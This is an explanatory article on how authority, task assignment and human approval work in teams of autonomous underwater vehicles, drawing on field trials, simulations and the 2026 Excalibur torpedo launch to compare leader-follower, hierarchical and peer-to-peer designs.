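# Authority in underwater vehicle teams: leaders, peers and human approval

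## What an underwater vehicle team is, and what authority over it means

An underwater vehicle is an uncrewed craft that works submerged and steers itself. Engineers often call it an AUV (autonomous underwater vehicle), and navies often call it a UUV (uncrewed underwater vehicle). Oceanographers use these vehicles to map the seabed and sample the water, energy companies use them to inspect pipelines, and navies use them to look for mines and submarines. They vary widely in size and cost. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes one that costs less than $3,000 to build from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts. The Royal Navy's experimental XV Excalibur is 12 metres long (Royal Navy, 2025).

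A team is a group of these vehicles working on one job. Several vehicles cover more seabed in a day than one, and they can correct each other's navigation by exchanging positions. Commanding such a team is unusual mainly because its members communicate poorly with each other and even worse with people.

### Why the vehicles lose contact

Seawater absorbs radio so strongly that Wi-Fi and ordinary radio signals fade within a few centimetres, as Durrant and colleagues note, and satellite positioning does not work below the surface either. Navies can reach submerged submarines with very-low-frequency radio, but this requires enormous antennas on shore and carries very little data, in one direction only. Underwater vehicles therefore communicate by sound, over acoustic links. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio travels through air.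 Two vehicles 3 kilometres apart need four seconds to exchange a question and an answer, not counting computing time. Echoes smear the signal, many messages never arrive, and two vehicles that transmit at once can garble each other's messages.

The link also carries very little data, only 30 bytes every 4 seconds (60 bits a second) in the fleet that Durrant and colleagues built. A status report with a vehicle's position, orientation, depth and a few warning flags takes 28 bytes, so one report fills one message. To prevent collisions, a lead vehicle asks each follower for its report in turn and moves on if it gets no reply within four seconds. With five followers, one round would take about twenty seconds.

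A vehicle that has found something could pack the object's position and depth, the time, a code for the kind of object and a confidence score into about 16 bytes and send it all in a single slot. A sonar image of the same object, at a modest 100 kilobytes, would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes of uninterrupted sending. Expensive modems reach thousands of bits a second at short range in good conditions, which would cut that to a few minutes, but their speed drops quickly with distance and noise. In practice, the rest of the team usually gets the finding vehicle's label for the object without the evidence for it.

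Reaching a human is harder still, because the human is usually above the water. The vehicle has to surface and raise an antenna, or find a relay, such as a buoy or surface craft, that can receive sound underwater and transmit radio above the surface. Surfacing takes time, interrupts the work and may reveal where the vehicle is. For their trials in Utah lakes and reservoirs, Durrant and colleagues solved the problem with a fixed acoustic beacon in the water that lets an operator monitor each vehicle's status. A fixed beacon works in a reservoir but not for a team that has travelled a hundred kilometres.

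Here, a vehicle is "out of contact" when it cannot exchange messages with a human in time for the human to affect the decision at hand. Being out of contact therefore depends on the decision as well as the equipment. A vehicle that passes a relay every two hours is in contact for a choice that can wait until the evening, but out of contact for one that must be made in the next ten minutes.

Submerged vehicles can sometimes receive messages from far away. In August 2025 the Royal Navy reported that, during an exercise in Australia, it had communicated with Excalibur while the vehicle was submerged on the other side of the world. The navy's headline described the vehicle as "controlled from across the world", but communicating with a vehicle does not necessarily mean controlling it. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) noted that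 it is unclear what technology the navy used, or how the vehicle and its control centre exchange a picture of the surroundings.

Losing satellite positioning also affects any permission with a boundary on a map, such as "only north of this line", because a vehicle can obey it only as accurately as it can estimate its own position. A submerged vehicle makes that estimate by adding up its own measured movements, and without an outside reference the error grows with time. Recognisable features on the seabed, or teammates that share their positions, can limit the error. Excalibur carries a very precise atomic clock that, according to The Maritime Executive, keeps its navigation accurate for much longer than was previously possible.

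### Computation, permission and answerability

People use the word authority for at least three things: working out what to do, approving it, and answering for the result. On a crewed ship, these are linked closely enough that the vagueness does little harm. A navigating officer works out a course, and the captain approves it. If the ship runs aground, investigators will want to question both of them, and perhaps the company that owns the ship.

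Computation concerns which machine works out what happens next. Permission concerns whose consent a decision needs before anything may act on it. Answerability concerns who must account for the result and bear any penalty. In an underwater vehicle team, computation can move from one vehicle to another within seconds, while a human may have given permission days earlier in port. Answerability stays with people and institutions, since no court can punish a vehicle.

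A lead vehicle that assigns work to five others has only computed an assignment. Because people naturally describe this as authority over the other vehicles, they can easily mistake its instruction for someone's consent. Software can also check whether a proposed action falls within limits that a human set. That check is useful, but it cannot supply a permission the human never gave.

The fleet in the Utah trials separates the three on a small scale. Each vehicle computes its own heading, speed and depth from waypoints that people loaded beforehand. The lead vehicle manages the exchange of messages. Durrant and colleagues write that they "keep a human operator in the loop", but the operator can currently send only an order to abort the mission. The researchers plan to add orders to surface, loiter or follow waypoints. Here the phrase means that a person can stop the mission, not that a person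 approves each step. That is enough for a lake survey. For an armed vehicle, the same phrase would leave unclear whether a person must approve an action before it happens or may only object to it if the link is working.

### Three structures, and Scharre's four

Three ways of organising a team recur in the engineering literature. In a leader-follower team, one vehicle decides and the others follow its instructions or movement. A hierarchical team has several levels, each taking orders from the level above and assigning work to the level below. A peer-to-peer team has no commanding vehicle. Its vehicles divide tasks using an allocation rule, which consists of a procedure and a scoring method that they all run.

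An older classification helps to place them: *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sets out four models of command for large groups of military robots, from most to least centralised. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

| Model in Scharre | How the group settles who does what | Communication it needs, on his account | Closest team structure |
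|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | All report to one planner, which tasks each robot individually | High bandwidth | Leader-follower |
| Hierarchical | "Squad" controllers task the robots below them and answer to controllers above | High bandwidth | Hierarchical |
| Consensus | Robots exchange messages and settle by vote or auction | Low bandwidth can be enough | Peer-to-peer |
| Emergent | Each robot reacts to what it observes of the others, as animals do in a flock | No direct messages | Peer-to-peer, or leader-follower where followers only copy movement |

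The match is inexact in two places. First, peer-to-peer covers both consensus and emergent coordination, which differ considerably for anyone trying to reconstruct a decision later. An auction involves bids that a vehicle can record, while flocking may involve no messages at all. Second, a follower that only keeps station on its leader behaves more like a bird in a flock than like a robot taking orders from a planner.

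The Utah fleet runs what its builders call a centralised arrangement over a link of 60 bits a second. This works because the fleet is small (one leader and two followers) and the leader only collects reports. A leader that also had to plan and assign new tasks would need more bandwidth. How much more depends on how often the plan changes, and a plan that people load before launch uses no bandwidth. Scharre's column on bandwidth would suggest that underwater teams should be decentralised because the acoustic link is so poor, but it is about swarms in general, with an aerial dogfight among its examples, and it gives no figures.

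Scharre also argued that the best swarm would change its model of command with circumstances, using bandwidth when it is available and falling back on decentralised decisions when it is not. An ordinary underwater mission comes close to this. The operator might approve a team that one vehicle directs, and six hours later, after the link to that vehicle is lost, the remaining vehicles might be settling tasks among themselves. The computation would then have moved to a structure that the operator may never have considered when giving permission.

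He also listed ways in which people might control such a group. They could write a detailed plan and let the robots adapt it, give only a broad task, or adjust the robots' goals and preferences. Several people could also divide the work, with one of them approving specific high-risk actions such as the use of force. Two of these methods correspond to the forms of consent that matter most for underwater teams, plan approval and act approval. In plan approval, a human authorises the team's mission and its limits in advance. In act approval, a human authorises one particular action by one particular vehicle shortly before it happens. Scharre's separate approver of force gives act approval, and that person needs a working link at the right moment. The answer would fit in a single byte, but it is difficult to get the approver enough information to make a sound decision.

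### Armed vehicles in trials

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy and the US Navy launched a practice version of the Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine, at a British test range on the west coast of Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reported that the two governments presented it as the first launch of its kind from an allied autonomous underwater platform. The trial was part of the technology work under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took place seven months after US Navy approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo* (2026). Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) called it "still just a proof of concept".

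The public accounts include very little about human control. The US Navy claimed that the test validated the mechanical, electrical and software integration of the weapon with the vehicle. The Maritime Executive wrote that the torpedo was "fired remotely", which is the closest any account comes to stating that a person gave the order. Tom's Hardware reported that Excalibur can run autonomously or by remote control, but not which mode the crew ashore used. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentioned a specialist management system fitted to Excalibur to fire and control the weapon, but a person could use such a system to order the shot either at the moment of firing or hours before.

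A person most likely ordered the launch. Excalibur fired a practice weapon on a torpedo range, where a link to people nearby is much easier to arrange than in the open ocean, and nobody has reported that it chose a target or a moment to fire. Outsiders cannot tell who authorised the launch, over what link, what information they had, or whether the vehicle could have launched without the order. The organisers seem to have left much of this for later. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reported that the follow-on work, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle and take up "command and control architectures".

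An exercise off California on 5–8 October 2026 came closer to a team. According to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise*, an uncrewed surface craft launched several underwater vehicles, which carried out simulated engagements (uses of a weapon against a target) on ships beyond the horizon. The companies had joined their systems together within 48 hours. In a second demonstration, an aircraft flew toward a "designated" target while information passed to an underwater vehicle, which could then head for the target itself. The article reads much like a company announcement, and it does not mention who designated the target or whether a person approved each run. A person may well have done both. These details matter because the official definition of an autonomous weapon system is, roughly, one that selects and engages targets without further human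 intervention.

The two trials show that the separate capabilities exist: a submerged vehicle can launch a heavy weapon, several underwater vehicles can work in one exercise, and machines can pass target information to other machines. Neither trial shows an armed team working out of contact and changing its own tasks.

### A six-vehicle mission

In a hypothetical mission, a navy sends out six underwater vehicles: a coordinator, four searchers and one armed vehicle. Before launch, a human operator on a ship approves a plan that allows the team to search a given rectangle of sea for 24 hours. The armed vehicle may engage one class of target, but only in the northern part of the rectangle. The plan contains no other rules about weapons.

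In hour 3 the operator loses contact with the team because the vehicles have moved beyond the range of the ship's acoustic link. The plan does not require them to turn back. In hour 9 one searcher detects an object in the southern part of the rectangle, and its software estimates a fair chance that the object belongs to the approved class.

How the team computes its next step depends on its structure. In a leader-follower team, the searcher reports to the coordinator, which picks a response. In a hierarchical team, the searcher reports to the vehicle that directs it, which may pass the report on to the coordinator. In a peer-to-peer team, the coordinator has no special role, and all six vehicles run the same allocation rule on the new information.

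Permission depends on what the operator approved in hour 0. The approval clearly covers searching in the south but not an engagement there. It is less clear whether the team may send a second searcher for a better look, keep the object under watch for the rest of the day, or bring the armed vehicle south so that it is close by if contact returns. Tracking the object and moving the armed vehicle are engagement-related actions, which bring the use of a weapon nearer without being the use of a weapon. The operator neither authorised nor forbade them. Also, after nine hours of accumulating error, an object that the searcher places just south of the line may really lie north of it, or the reverse.

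The operator who approved the plan, the commander who ordered the mission, or the people who wrote and tested the allocation rule could be held accountable, but none of them knows about the object yet. The operator will learn of it when a vehicle surfaces or comes back within range of the ship, and by then the team may have made several more assignments based on a 16-byte report.

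## Leader-follower teams: one vehicle assigns the work

Engineers use the word "leader" for two jobs. In one, a vehicle moves and the others follow its movement. In the other, a vehicle collects reports, decides which of the others should do what, and sends them orders. Papers on "leader-follower" control often use the term only for the first. Only a leader that assigns tasks makes decisions that a human might want to approve beforehand or trace afterwards.

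### Leading by movement

*Formation control of multiple autonomous underwater vehicles*, a 2023 review, defines formation control as keeping vehicles in a prescribed shape, at controlled distances and bearings from each other, while the group travels along a route. Kempker, Ran and van Schuppen simulated a simple version with three vehicles in *A Formation Flying Algorithm for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2011). The leader regularly broadcasts its position. Each follower adds a fixed offset, say 50 metres to the left, and steers for the resulting point. It sends nothing while it is within a set distance of that point. If a current pushes it further out, it sends its actual position, and the leader adjusts course so that the follower can catch up.

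The leader in this scheme tracks an outside signal, which could come from another vehicle or a search plan, instead of choosing the route itself. *Real-Time Reconfiguration and Connectivity Maintenance for AUVs Network Under External Disturbances* (2024) describes a chain in which a base computer gives the trajectory only to the first vehicle. That vehicle broadcasts its position and the desired spacing to the next one, so a vehicle in the middle of the chain both follows and leads.

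Following another vehicle can still affect permission. If the armed vehicle in the six-vehicle mission only keeps station on the coordinator, it goes south whenever the coordinator does. The weapon would then move closer to the object without any software having weighed the reasons for and against the move.

### Leading by assigning tasks

In *Allocating AUVs for Mine Map Development in MCM* (2006), Rajala and Edwards of the University of Idaho simulated a mine-hunting team whose leader gives orders. The team sweeps an area in parallel lanes, with spare vehicles travelling behind. When a vehicle in the lanes detects an object, it reports the object's grid cell. The leader orders a spare to inspect the object, and the spare looks from several angles and reports either a rock or a mine. The leader can also tell a vehicle to replace a lost one, change role or report its position, and it can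 call for a new search pattern.

Rajala and Edwards compared two ways for the leader to choose a spare. In the simpler one, the leader sends the closest spare. In the other, it gives each pairing of a spare and an object three scores between 0 and 1, based on how few objects the spare already has, how far the object lies behind the leader, and whether the object lies in the spare's own lane or in water the team has already searched. The leader multiplies the three scores and orders the pairing with the highest product. A busy spare with the object in its own lane (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36) would be chosen over an idle spare with the object outside its lane (1.0 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). If every product is zero, the leader waits.

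Over 50 simulated runs, the scoring method did about 28 per cent better than sending the closest spare. Performance was measured by adding up how far the spares strayed from the formation, with a penalty for uninspected objects. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 per cent of the average for both methods. The measure rewards a tidy formation more directly than a quick inspection. The designers chose that priority, and an operator who approves the team's plan accepts it, perhaps without knowing.

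### One cycle, step by step

On the Utah fleet's link, a leader needs up to four seconds to poll each of its five followers. Suppose an order and its confirmation take just as long. At a distance of 3 kilometres, sound's travel time adds another four seconds to each exchange.

| Step | What happens | Vehicles close together | Vehicles 3 km from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The leader calls the five followers in turn, and each reports its position and status | 20 s | 40 s |
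| Decision | The leader updates its picture and scores the possible assignments | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Orders | The leader sends each follower an order, and each confirms it | 20 s | 40 s |
| Whole cycle | | about 40 s | about 80 s |

At 1.5 metres a second, a vehicle travels 60 metres in the shorter cycle and 120 in the longer. The leader could save time by putting all the orders in one broadcast. An order containing a vehicle number, a task code and a grid cell fits in four bytes, so five orders would fit in one 30-byte message and the cycle would drop to about 24 seconds. The leader would then not know which vehicles had received the orders until the next round of reports.

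Lost messages do more damage than delay. If one exchange in four fails, the leader of a six-vehicle team receives all five reports in only about 24 per cent of cycles, so it usually decides with at least one report missing or out of date. Rajala and Edwards avoided this problem by assuming perfect communication. They gave each vehicle a five-second turn to transmit, so each vehicle in a team of six transmits every 30 seconds. Their leader sends one order per turn, so if the team finds three objects at once, the third order goes out a minute after the first.

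A human's approval would fit most naturally between the leader's decision and its orders. With a relay in range, the question and answer would add about eight seconds, plus the time the person needs to think. When the team is out of contact, the leader gives its orders without asking.

### Two fleets in the water

The Utah fleet is called CoUGARs, for Configurable Underwater Group of Autonomous Robots. Its leader, a modified BlueROV (a small commercial underwater robot), starts every exchange with the two followers. Durrant and colleagues report no task orders from the leader, so the tests covered only the polling half of the cycle.

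The operator sends the abort command through the fixed beacon rather than through the leader, so a person should be able to stop the mission even if the leader has failed, provided the vehicles can receive the beacon's signal. The beacon also recorded the messages between the vehicles, so people still have a log if a vehicle is lost.

Durrant and colleagues report more than twenty field operations, all in fairly calm fresh water and some only to tune the steering of a single vehicle. They do not say how many polls went unanswered, which is what a designer would most want to know before adding orders to the cycle.

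In September 2018, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested three small SandShark vehicles on the Charles River in Boston. The vehicles took both their positions and their commands from a single beacon, which was towed by a motorboat and sounded once a second. Each vehicle carried a very precise clock synchronised with the beacon and a cluster of underwater microphones. The delay of each sound gave the distance to the beacon, and the differences in arrival time between microphones gave the direction. Because the vehicles never transmitted, a larger team would have needed no extra messages.

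An operator on the boat used a rotary switch to choose which of four chirps the beacon made. Each chirp triggered a behaviour that the engineers had loaded into every vehicle before launch, with settings that differed between vehicles to keep them apart. In the first mission, one chirp made the vehicles circle the beacon at 18, 36 and 48 metres, and another made them circle three separate points. The third sent them home, and the fourth made them stop and float up. A vehicle changed behaviour only after identifying the same chirp three times in a row. The operator could also move the whole pattern by driving the boat, since the vehicles steered relative to the beacon.

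In six deployments of 45 to 65 minutes, all three vehicles always identified the right command within a few seconds of each other. About 68 per cent of their position estimates fell within 7.9 metres of those from a separate acoustic system, while one vehicle's unaided estimate drifted by as much as 210 metres. In the last mission the team surveyed an area of about 120 by 220 metres. The river was only a few metres deep, and the beacon's range was a few hundred metres. The vehicles could not confirm a command or report a fault, so the engineers tied floats to them to track them. Rypkema, one of the engineers, has since suggested in ECO Magazine's *WHOI Engineers Work to Adapt Swarming Capabilities for Low-Cost UUVs* that low-cost methods could support swarms of ten to hundreds of "follower" vehicles.

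In this scheme a person does the leader's job, choosing from a menu of four behaviours, and the team must stay within acoustic range of that person's beacon. The vehicles recognise a command by the form of its sound and don't check who sent it. This let the engineers end the first and last missions by switching off the boat's beacon and playing the "return" chirp from another beacon on the dock, and all three vehicles came in. They would presumably also have obeyed a stranger's beacon that copied the chirps and their timing.

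### When the leader stops answering

Many published designs do not address this problem. *Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control* (2024) reviews earlier schemes for underwater formations and finds several that assume every message arrives. But a team is quite likely to lose its leader on a long mission. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models the loss of search vehicles as random events at a constant rate. If each of the six vehicles had, say, a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any hour, the chance of losing the leader during a 24-hour mission would be about 21 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one vehicle would be about 76 per cent.

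In that model, the area a lost vehicle searched counts as unsearched unless the vehicle had already shared its results. Sharing results improved coverage significantly, even if neighbours shared them only when they met at the edge of their areas. Rajala and Edwards had every vehicle build the full map for the same reason, since a record held only by the leader would be lost with the leader.

The followers first have to detect that the leader has gone. As Rajala and Edwards point out, it is hard to tell a lost vehicle from a lost link. A follower can only count missed polls and give up after a set number, which engineers call a time-out. Suppose a follower misses a quarter of the polls at random and each cycle takes 40 seconds. If it gives up after three misses, it waits two minutes but wrongly declares the leader lost about 25 times a day. If it waits for eight misses, it makes that mistake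 about once in forty days, but it spends more than five minutes without orders when the leader has gone. In practice, missed polls also come in clusters, because a ridge or a layer of warmer water can block sound for an hour, so even a long time-out will sometimes be wrong.

Once the followers agree that the leader has gone, the simplest way to replace it is fixed succession. Before launch, people load a list under which vehicle 2 takes over from vehicle 1, and vehicle 3 from vehicle 2. The Idaho design suits this well because every vehicle has a permanent number, runs the same logic and can take any role. The workload passes easily because the successor already has the map, which records which cells the team has scanned, which contain objects and which are dangerous. The map does not record permissions, and none of the team's messages can transfer one. The successor therefore gets the old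 leader's work and any limits programmed into every vehicle, but a permission that the operator gave to the leader alone passes on only if the plan provides for it. With a fixed list, the operator can settle this in port, for example by letting vehicle 2 extend the search area but not vehicle 3.

In an election, the surviving vehicles choose the leader themselves. *Pattern Formation for Fat Robots with Lights* (2023) notes that identical robots cannot elect a leader without using chance, because they would all reach the same result. In its method, each of n robots flips a weighted coin that gives it a one-in-n chance of staying in the contest, and the robots repeat the round until exactly one is left. With five robots, a round succeeds about 41 per cent of the time, so they need two or three rounds on average. Underwater vehicles do not need coins, because they have serial numbers and can,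 for instance, choose the lowest number that answers. On the Utah link, one round of answers from five vehicles would take about 20 seconds.

*Controlling Swarms* (2018) uses random timers to choose a leader, so that the swarm doesn't depend on one special robot whose loss would disable it. Every robot starts as a candidate, and the first whose timer runs out sends a signal that makes the others drop out. More than one candidate can survive this, and the risk is greater underwater because sound signals take time to arrive. If five vehicles pick random times within a minute and a signal takes two seconds to reach the others, there is about a 16 per cent chance that a second vehicle signals before it hears the first. Spreading the timers over ten minutes cuts this to under 2 per cent, but the team then goes longer without a leader.

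An operator who approves a plan that lets the vehicles elect a new leader cannot know which vehicle will win. If the winner can use all of the original leader's permissions, the operator has in effect granted them to every vehicle that could win. A more cautious plan would let the elected leader finish the tasks already assigned, and leave anything that depends on the original leader's permissions until a human is back in contact. Approving the use of a weapon raises further legal questions.

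The followers could also join another team. *Formation Control of a Multi-Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Event-Triggered Mechanism* (2021), from Harbin Engineering University in China, addresses the paralysis of a formation when its leader fails. In its simulations, the Hungarian algorithm (a standard method for finding the set of pairings with the lowest total penalty) distributes the stranded followers among leaders that still work. The penalties depend mainly on distance, speed, remaining energy and the quality of the sound link. They don't reflect what a human has allowed each formation to do, so a vehicle sent out to survey could end up under a leader with a different mission and different limits. Designers can add a penalty for particular pairings, which the Harbin study uses for differences in vehicle performance. They could set it high enough to prevent forbidden pairings.

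### One team, two leaders

Suppose a ridge splits the six-vehicle team into two groups, with the coordinator and two searchers on one side and the armed vehicle and the other two searchers on the other. The coordinator stops hearing from the second group and plans without it. When their time-out expires, the vehicles in the second group correctly follow the election rule and choose their own leader, which leaves the team with two.

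Two leaders may send vehicles to the same place, and each may leave a gap that it expects the other side to cover. Together they can also exceed a numerical limit. If the plan lets the leader send one vehicle to the surface every six hours, to limit the chance of discovery, two leaders can send two when the operator approved only one. Each leader's own record will still show that it complied.

A team can end up with two leaders even without a split. *Unreliable Sensors for Reliable Efficient Robots* (2021) simulated an election that picks the robot closest to the centre of the group, and found that small measurement errors produced two winners for some robot positions. Vehicles that estimate their own positions by adding up their movements have much larger errors.

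Databases that run across many computers have the same problem, and they commonly solve it with a majority rule. A vehicle may lead only if more than half of the original team accepts it, which means four vehicles in a team of six. Two groups cannot both have four, so there is never more than one new leader. The old leader must also stop giving orders once it has lost its majority, and a timer can enforce this. For example, the old leader might stop after ten minutes without hearing from three others, while the rest wait fifteen minutes before electing a new one. Each new leader also takes a higher number than the last, so when the groups meet again, every vehicle obeys the leader with the highest number.

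This rule sometimes leaves a team without a leader. In the split above, neither side has four vehicles, so both must follow a fallback plan that people chose before launch, such as finishing the current lane or going home. If three vehicles have actually sunk, the other three cannot elect a leader either, even though they still work. None of the trials described above deliberately split a team, so it is unclear how often this would happen underwater. For searches, I would expect operators to accept two leaders and some duplicated work, but when a permission must not be used twice, there is good reason to prefer a team that stops.

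### What the human gains and what the human risks

Losing the leader disrupts some teams less than others. *Decentralized Control of Multiple Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Edwards, 2006) describes a leader that only broadcasts its position, while every vehicle holds the waypoints for the whole mission. In computer simulations, the formation tolerated the loss of any vehicle, including the leader. Trials on a lake in Idaho, which used human-operated surface craft to keep testing inexpensive, showed that the formation control was feasible. A leader that assigns tasks is harder to replace, but it also does more for the human operator.

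The first benefit of having a leader is that the operator needs to address only one vehicle. An operator who regains contact for two minutes can send one new instruction to the leader, which passes it on in the next round of orders. This works only if the operator knows which vehicle is leading. If the vehicles have elected a new leader, or if they take turns leading, the operator may have to spend part of those two minutes finding out.

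A leader also keeps a single record of the team's decisions. Its log can show which reports it had, how it scored the options and which order it sent, so a decision is much easier to reconstruct than one spread over six vehicles. Investigators would still want the followers' logs, since a follower that missed an order will have done something else.

The leader sends ten messages in the cycle above while each follower sends two, which drains the leader's battery faster and makes it easier to detect. Kempker and colleagues suggest switching roles occasionally to share the load. That would also spread the record of decisions across several vehicles, and the operator would have to approve each of them as a leader.

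Capture of the leader is a more serious risk than its failure, because the team at least has a chance to notice a failure. Someone who takes control of the leader, or imitates its messages convincingly, can direct every follower. The usual defence is to attach proof of the sender to each order, but the acoustic link leaves little room for it. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which would occupy three messages and twelve seconds, while the Utah status report leaves two bytes free. A short code computed from a secret key would fit into an order, but if all the vehicles hold the same key, anyone who recovers one vehicle from the seabed may be able to extract the key and give orders to the rest.

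## Hierarchical teams: authority passed down in levels

In a hierarchical team, each level can decide some things without asking the level above. A mid-level vehicle might choose which of its searchers inspects an object but need permission to send one outside its area. A description of a hierarchy has to list what each level can decide alone, because a chart of who reports to whom doesn't show this.

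A leader-follower team can grow without becoming a hierarchy. If one leader assigns every task to twelve followers, the team only needs a longer round of polling, about 48 seconds at the Utah fleet's four seconds per vehicle. The team becomes a hierarchy if the leader instead directs three section leaders, who each direct three searchers. It still has twelve reports to send, and if all the vehicles are within acoustic range of each other, they must take turns and need the same 48 seconds. The hierarchy saves time if the sections are far enough apart to transmit at the same time, which cuts the round to about 24 seconds, or if the section leaders handle some reports themselves.

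Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP*, divide decisions among the single vehicle, the cluster of vehicles and the human operators according to how fast information travels. Computers inside a vehicle exchange about 100 megabytes a second, while vehicles exchange about 100 bytes a minute over acoustic links, some 60 million times less. Information takes 10 to 30 minutes to reach the operators or come back. Operators can redirect the vehicles at most once an hour, for instance after a new forecast, while a vehicle tracking a whale by its calls has to react alone. Benjamin and colleagues still want operators involved, because an experienced person can send vehicles ahead to where something is about to happen. Delay determines which level can decide in time, but people still have to choose which decisions to leave to that level.

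### STARFISH: a submarine's officers in software

The National University of Singapore started STARFISH (Small Team of Autonomous Robotic Fish) in 2006 to build cheap vehicles for small teams. The basic vehicle is 1.6 metres long and weighs less than 45 kilograms. Its designers copied the command structure of a crewed submarine but put all of it inside each vehicle. Programs called agents fill the officers' roles and work by exchanging messages. Tan, Chitre and Vadakkepat arrange these agents in three levels in *Hierarchical Agent-based Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*.

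| Level | Agents | What the level settles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory | Captain, Chief Scientist, Safety Officer | Whether to change or abort the mission, and how to handle faults |
| Mission | Executive Officer | The order of tasks and the path between the points in the mission file |
| Vehicle | Path Executor, Obstacle Detector, Chart Checker, Scientist, Health Monitor | Steering, depth and small detours |

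If the sonar picks up an unknown obstacle on the path, the Chart Checker tries a small detour. If that fails, the Executive Officer plans a new path, and if it cannot find one, the mission ends. The Captain handles software faults. It resets the faulty program and restarts it if the reset fails. If the restart also fails, it aborts the mission and notifies the operator.

The Captain starts a mission only when the operator sends the command, but any of the three supervisory agents may abort it. If the vehicle springs a leak, the Safety Officer cuts all power without consulting the Captain. *Design and Development of Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, an earlier paper by Tan, Chitre and colleagues, describes a version in which the Safety Officer also drops the ballast. In *Teamwork among AUVs*, Chitre (2010) adds that the Safety Officer can bring the vehicle up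 if the command software itself seems to be malfunctioning. Making a mission easier to stop than to start is sensible for a survey, where a needless abort wastes a day's work, but it would be riskier on a mission where surfacing reveals the vehicle.

In January 2010 the engineers ran two vehicles together in a channel off Singapore. One surveyed in parallel lanes with a sonar but navigated poorly. The other had an accurate speed sensor and kept working out where to go so that the distance between them would best correct the survey vehicle's position. Tan and colleagues needed to make only minor changes to each vehicle's Captain. *STARFISH*, by Koay, Tan and colleagues, explains that both vehicles stayed on the surface so that the engineers could check the results against satellite positions. The acoustic modem works poorly at the surface, so the engineers calculated the distances from the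 satellite positions and gave the survey vehicle a new one every 20 seconds. Without these updates it drifted well to the east while its own estimate showed it on track. The trial therefore tested how the vehicles divided the work but not whether they could do so over a real acoustic link.

Each of the two vehicles had a complete hierarchy inside it, and their Captains cooperated, with neither vehicle commanding the other. Chitre describes the team's behaviour as a complex result of agents interacting across vehicles. He says that ensuring this behaviour is desirable and robust is an active area of research.

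Tan and Chitre report in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that the first design also overloaded one of its agents, which made the system less reliable and harder to maintain. Their revised version spreads the planning over specialist agents. The Captain broadcasts each leg of the mission, waits for replies from agents that can plan it, and picks one from a priority list. If none replies, it aborts.

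The team tested this version at Tuas, Singapore, in August 2012. While a vehicle surveyed in lanes, its software simulated detecting a target. The agent monitoring the sonar requested new points from the other agents, and the vehicle dropped its planned route, passed over the target again and went to its end point. This was a small example of a vehicle changing its own task without asking the operator. The operator's main limit on the vehicle in this design is a geofence, a boundary on the map that the Safety Officer monitors separately from the agents that plan. It restricts only where a vehicle goes, so it would allow any number of second looks inside the boundary.

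### Unified Command and Control: from ship to rudder

*Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010) describes a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which commands pass from one operator on a ship to a mixed group of underwater vehicles and robotic kayaks, and then between two computers inside each vehicle. The "backseat" computer runs the autonomy software and sends a desired heading, speed and depth to the "frontseat" computer, which works the motors and rudders. The backseat computer sends the same kind of command whether a vehicle turns by tilting a thruster or by running two thrusters at different speeds.

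The backseat computer treats an order as one consideration among several. Separate modules, such as those for following a route and avoiding collisions, score the possible headings, speeds and depths, and the software picks the best overall combination up to four times a second. In a 2008 trial off Italy, two kayaks had orders to trail an underwater vehicle at 100 metres and relay its messages. They ended up to the left of their assigned positions because avoiding the research ship had a higher priority.

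Orders have to be short. The command for an underwater vehicle packs 22 fields into 31 bytes by giving each number only as many bits as its allowed range needs. A whole number takes log₂(max − min + 2) bits, rounded up, so a depth between 0 and 100 metres takes 7 bits instead of the usual 32. The formula leaves room for one extra code, which means "no valid number". If the operator types 120 metres, the vehicle receives that code instead of a depth. The range therefore limits what anyone can order later, but the vehicle's software still has to handle the code safely.

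The messages don't include a description of their own format, so the ship and the vehicle need identical templates. Suppose the ship's template allows depths of 0 to 100 metres, while the vehicle has an old copy that allows 10 to 110. The vehicle would then decode an order for 30 metres as a valid order for 40. To keep settings consistent, Schneider and Schmidt arrange them in a tree, with shared settings at the top and individual vehicles at the bottom. A change to a shared setting reaches every vehicle, and so would a mistake. These settings, which people load before launch, determine which states an operator can command during the mission.

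The engineers developed and tested the system in six trials between January 2008 and September 2009, with up to three underwater vehicles and three kayaks. Off the Italian island of Elba, in about 100 metres of water, the fastest transmissions reached up to 1.6 kilometres. In about 20 metres of water off Florida, the links failed for tens of minutes at a time.

The Florida trial also required two vehicles to circle a mine-like object while keeping a constant angle between them, but no message had a field for agreeing on this. The engineers added a few lines to the status report template, and the manoeuvre worked. The operator ordered it, and the vehicles stayed synchronised by exchanging status reports.

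The order in which a vehicle sends its reports affects what the operator can supervise. In the MIT system, a message type's priority is its importance multiplied by the time since the vehicle last sent one, divided by how long such a message stays useful. Suppose reports of a detected object have importance 4, status reports have importance 1, and both stay useful for a minute. If the vehicle sends an object report every minute, a status report overtakes it after waiting a little over four minutes. Without this rule, the operator might never learn the condition of a vehicle that kept finding objects.

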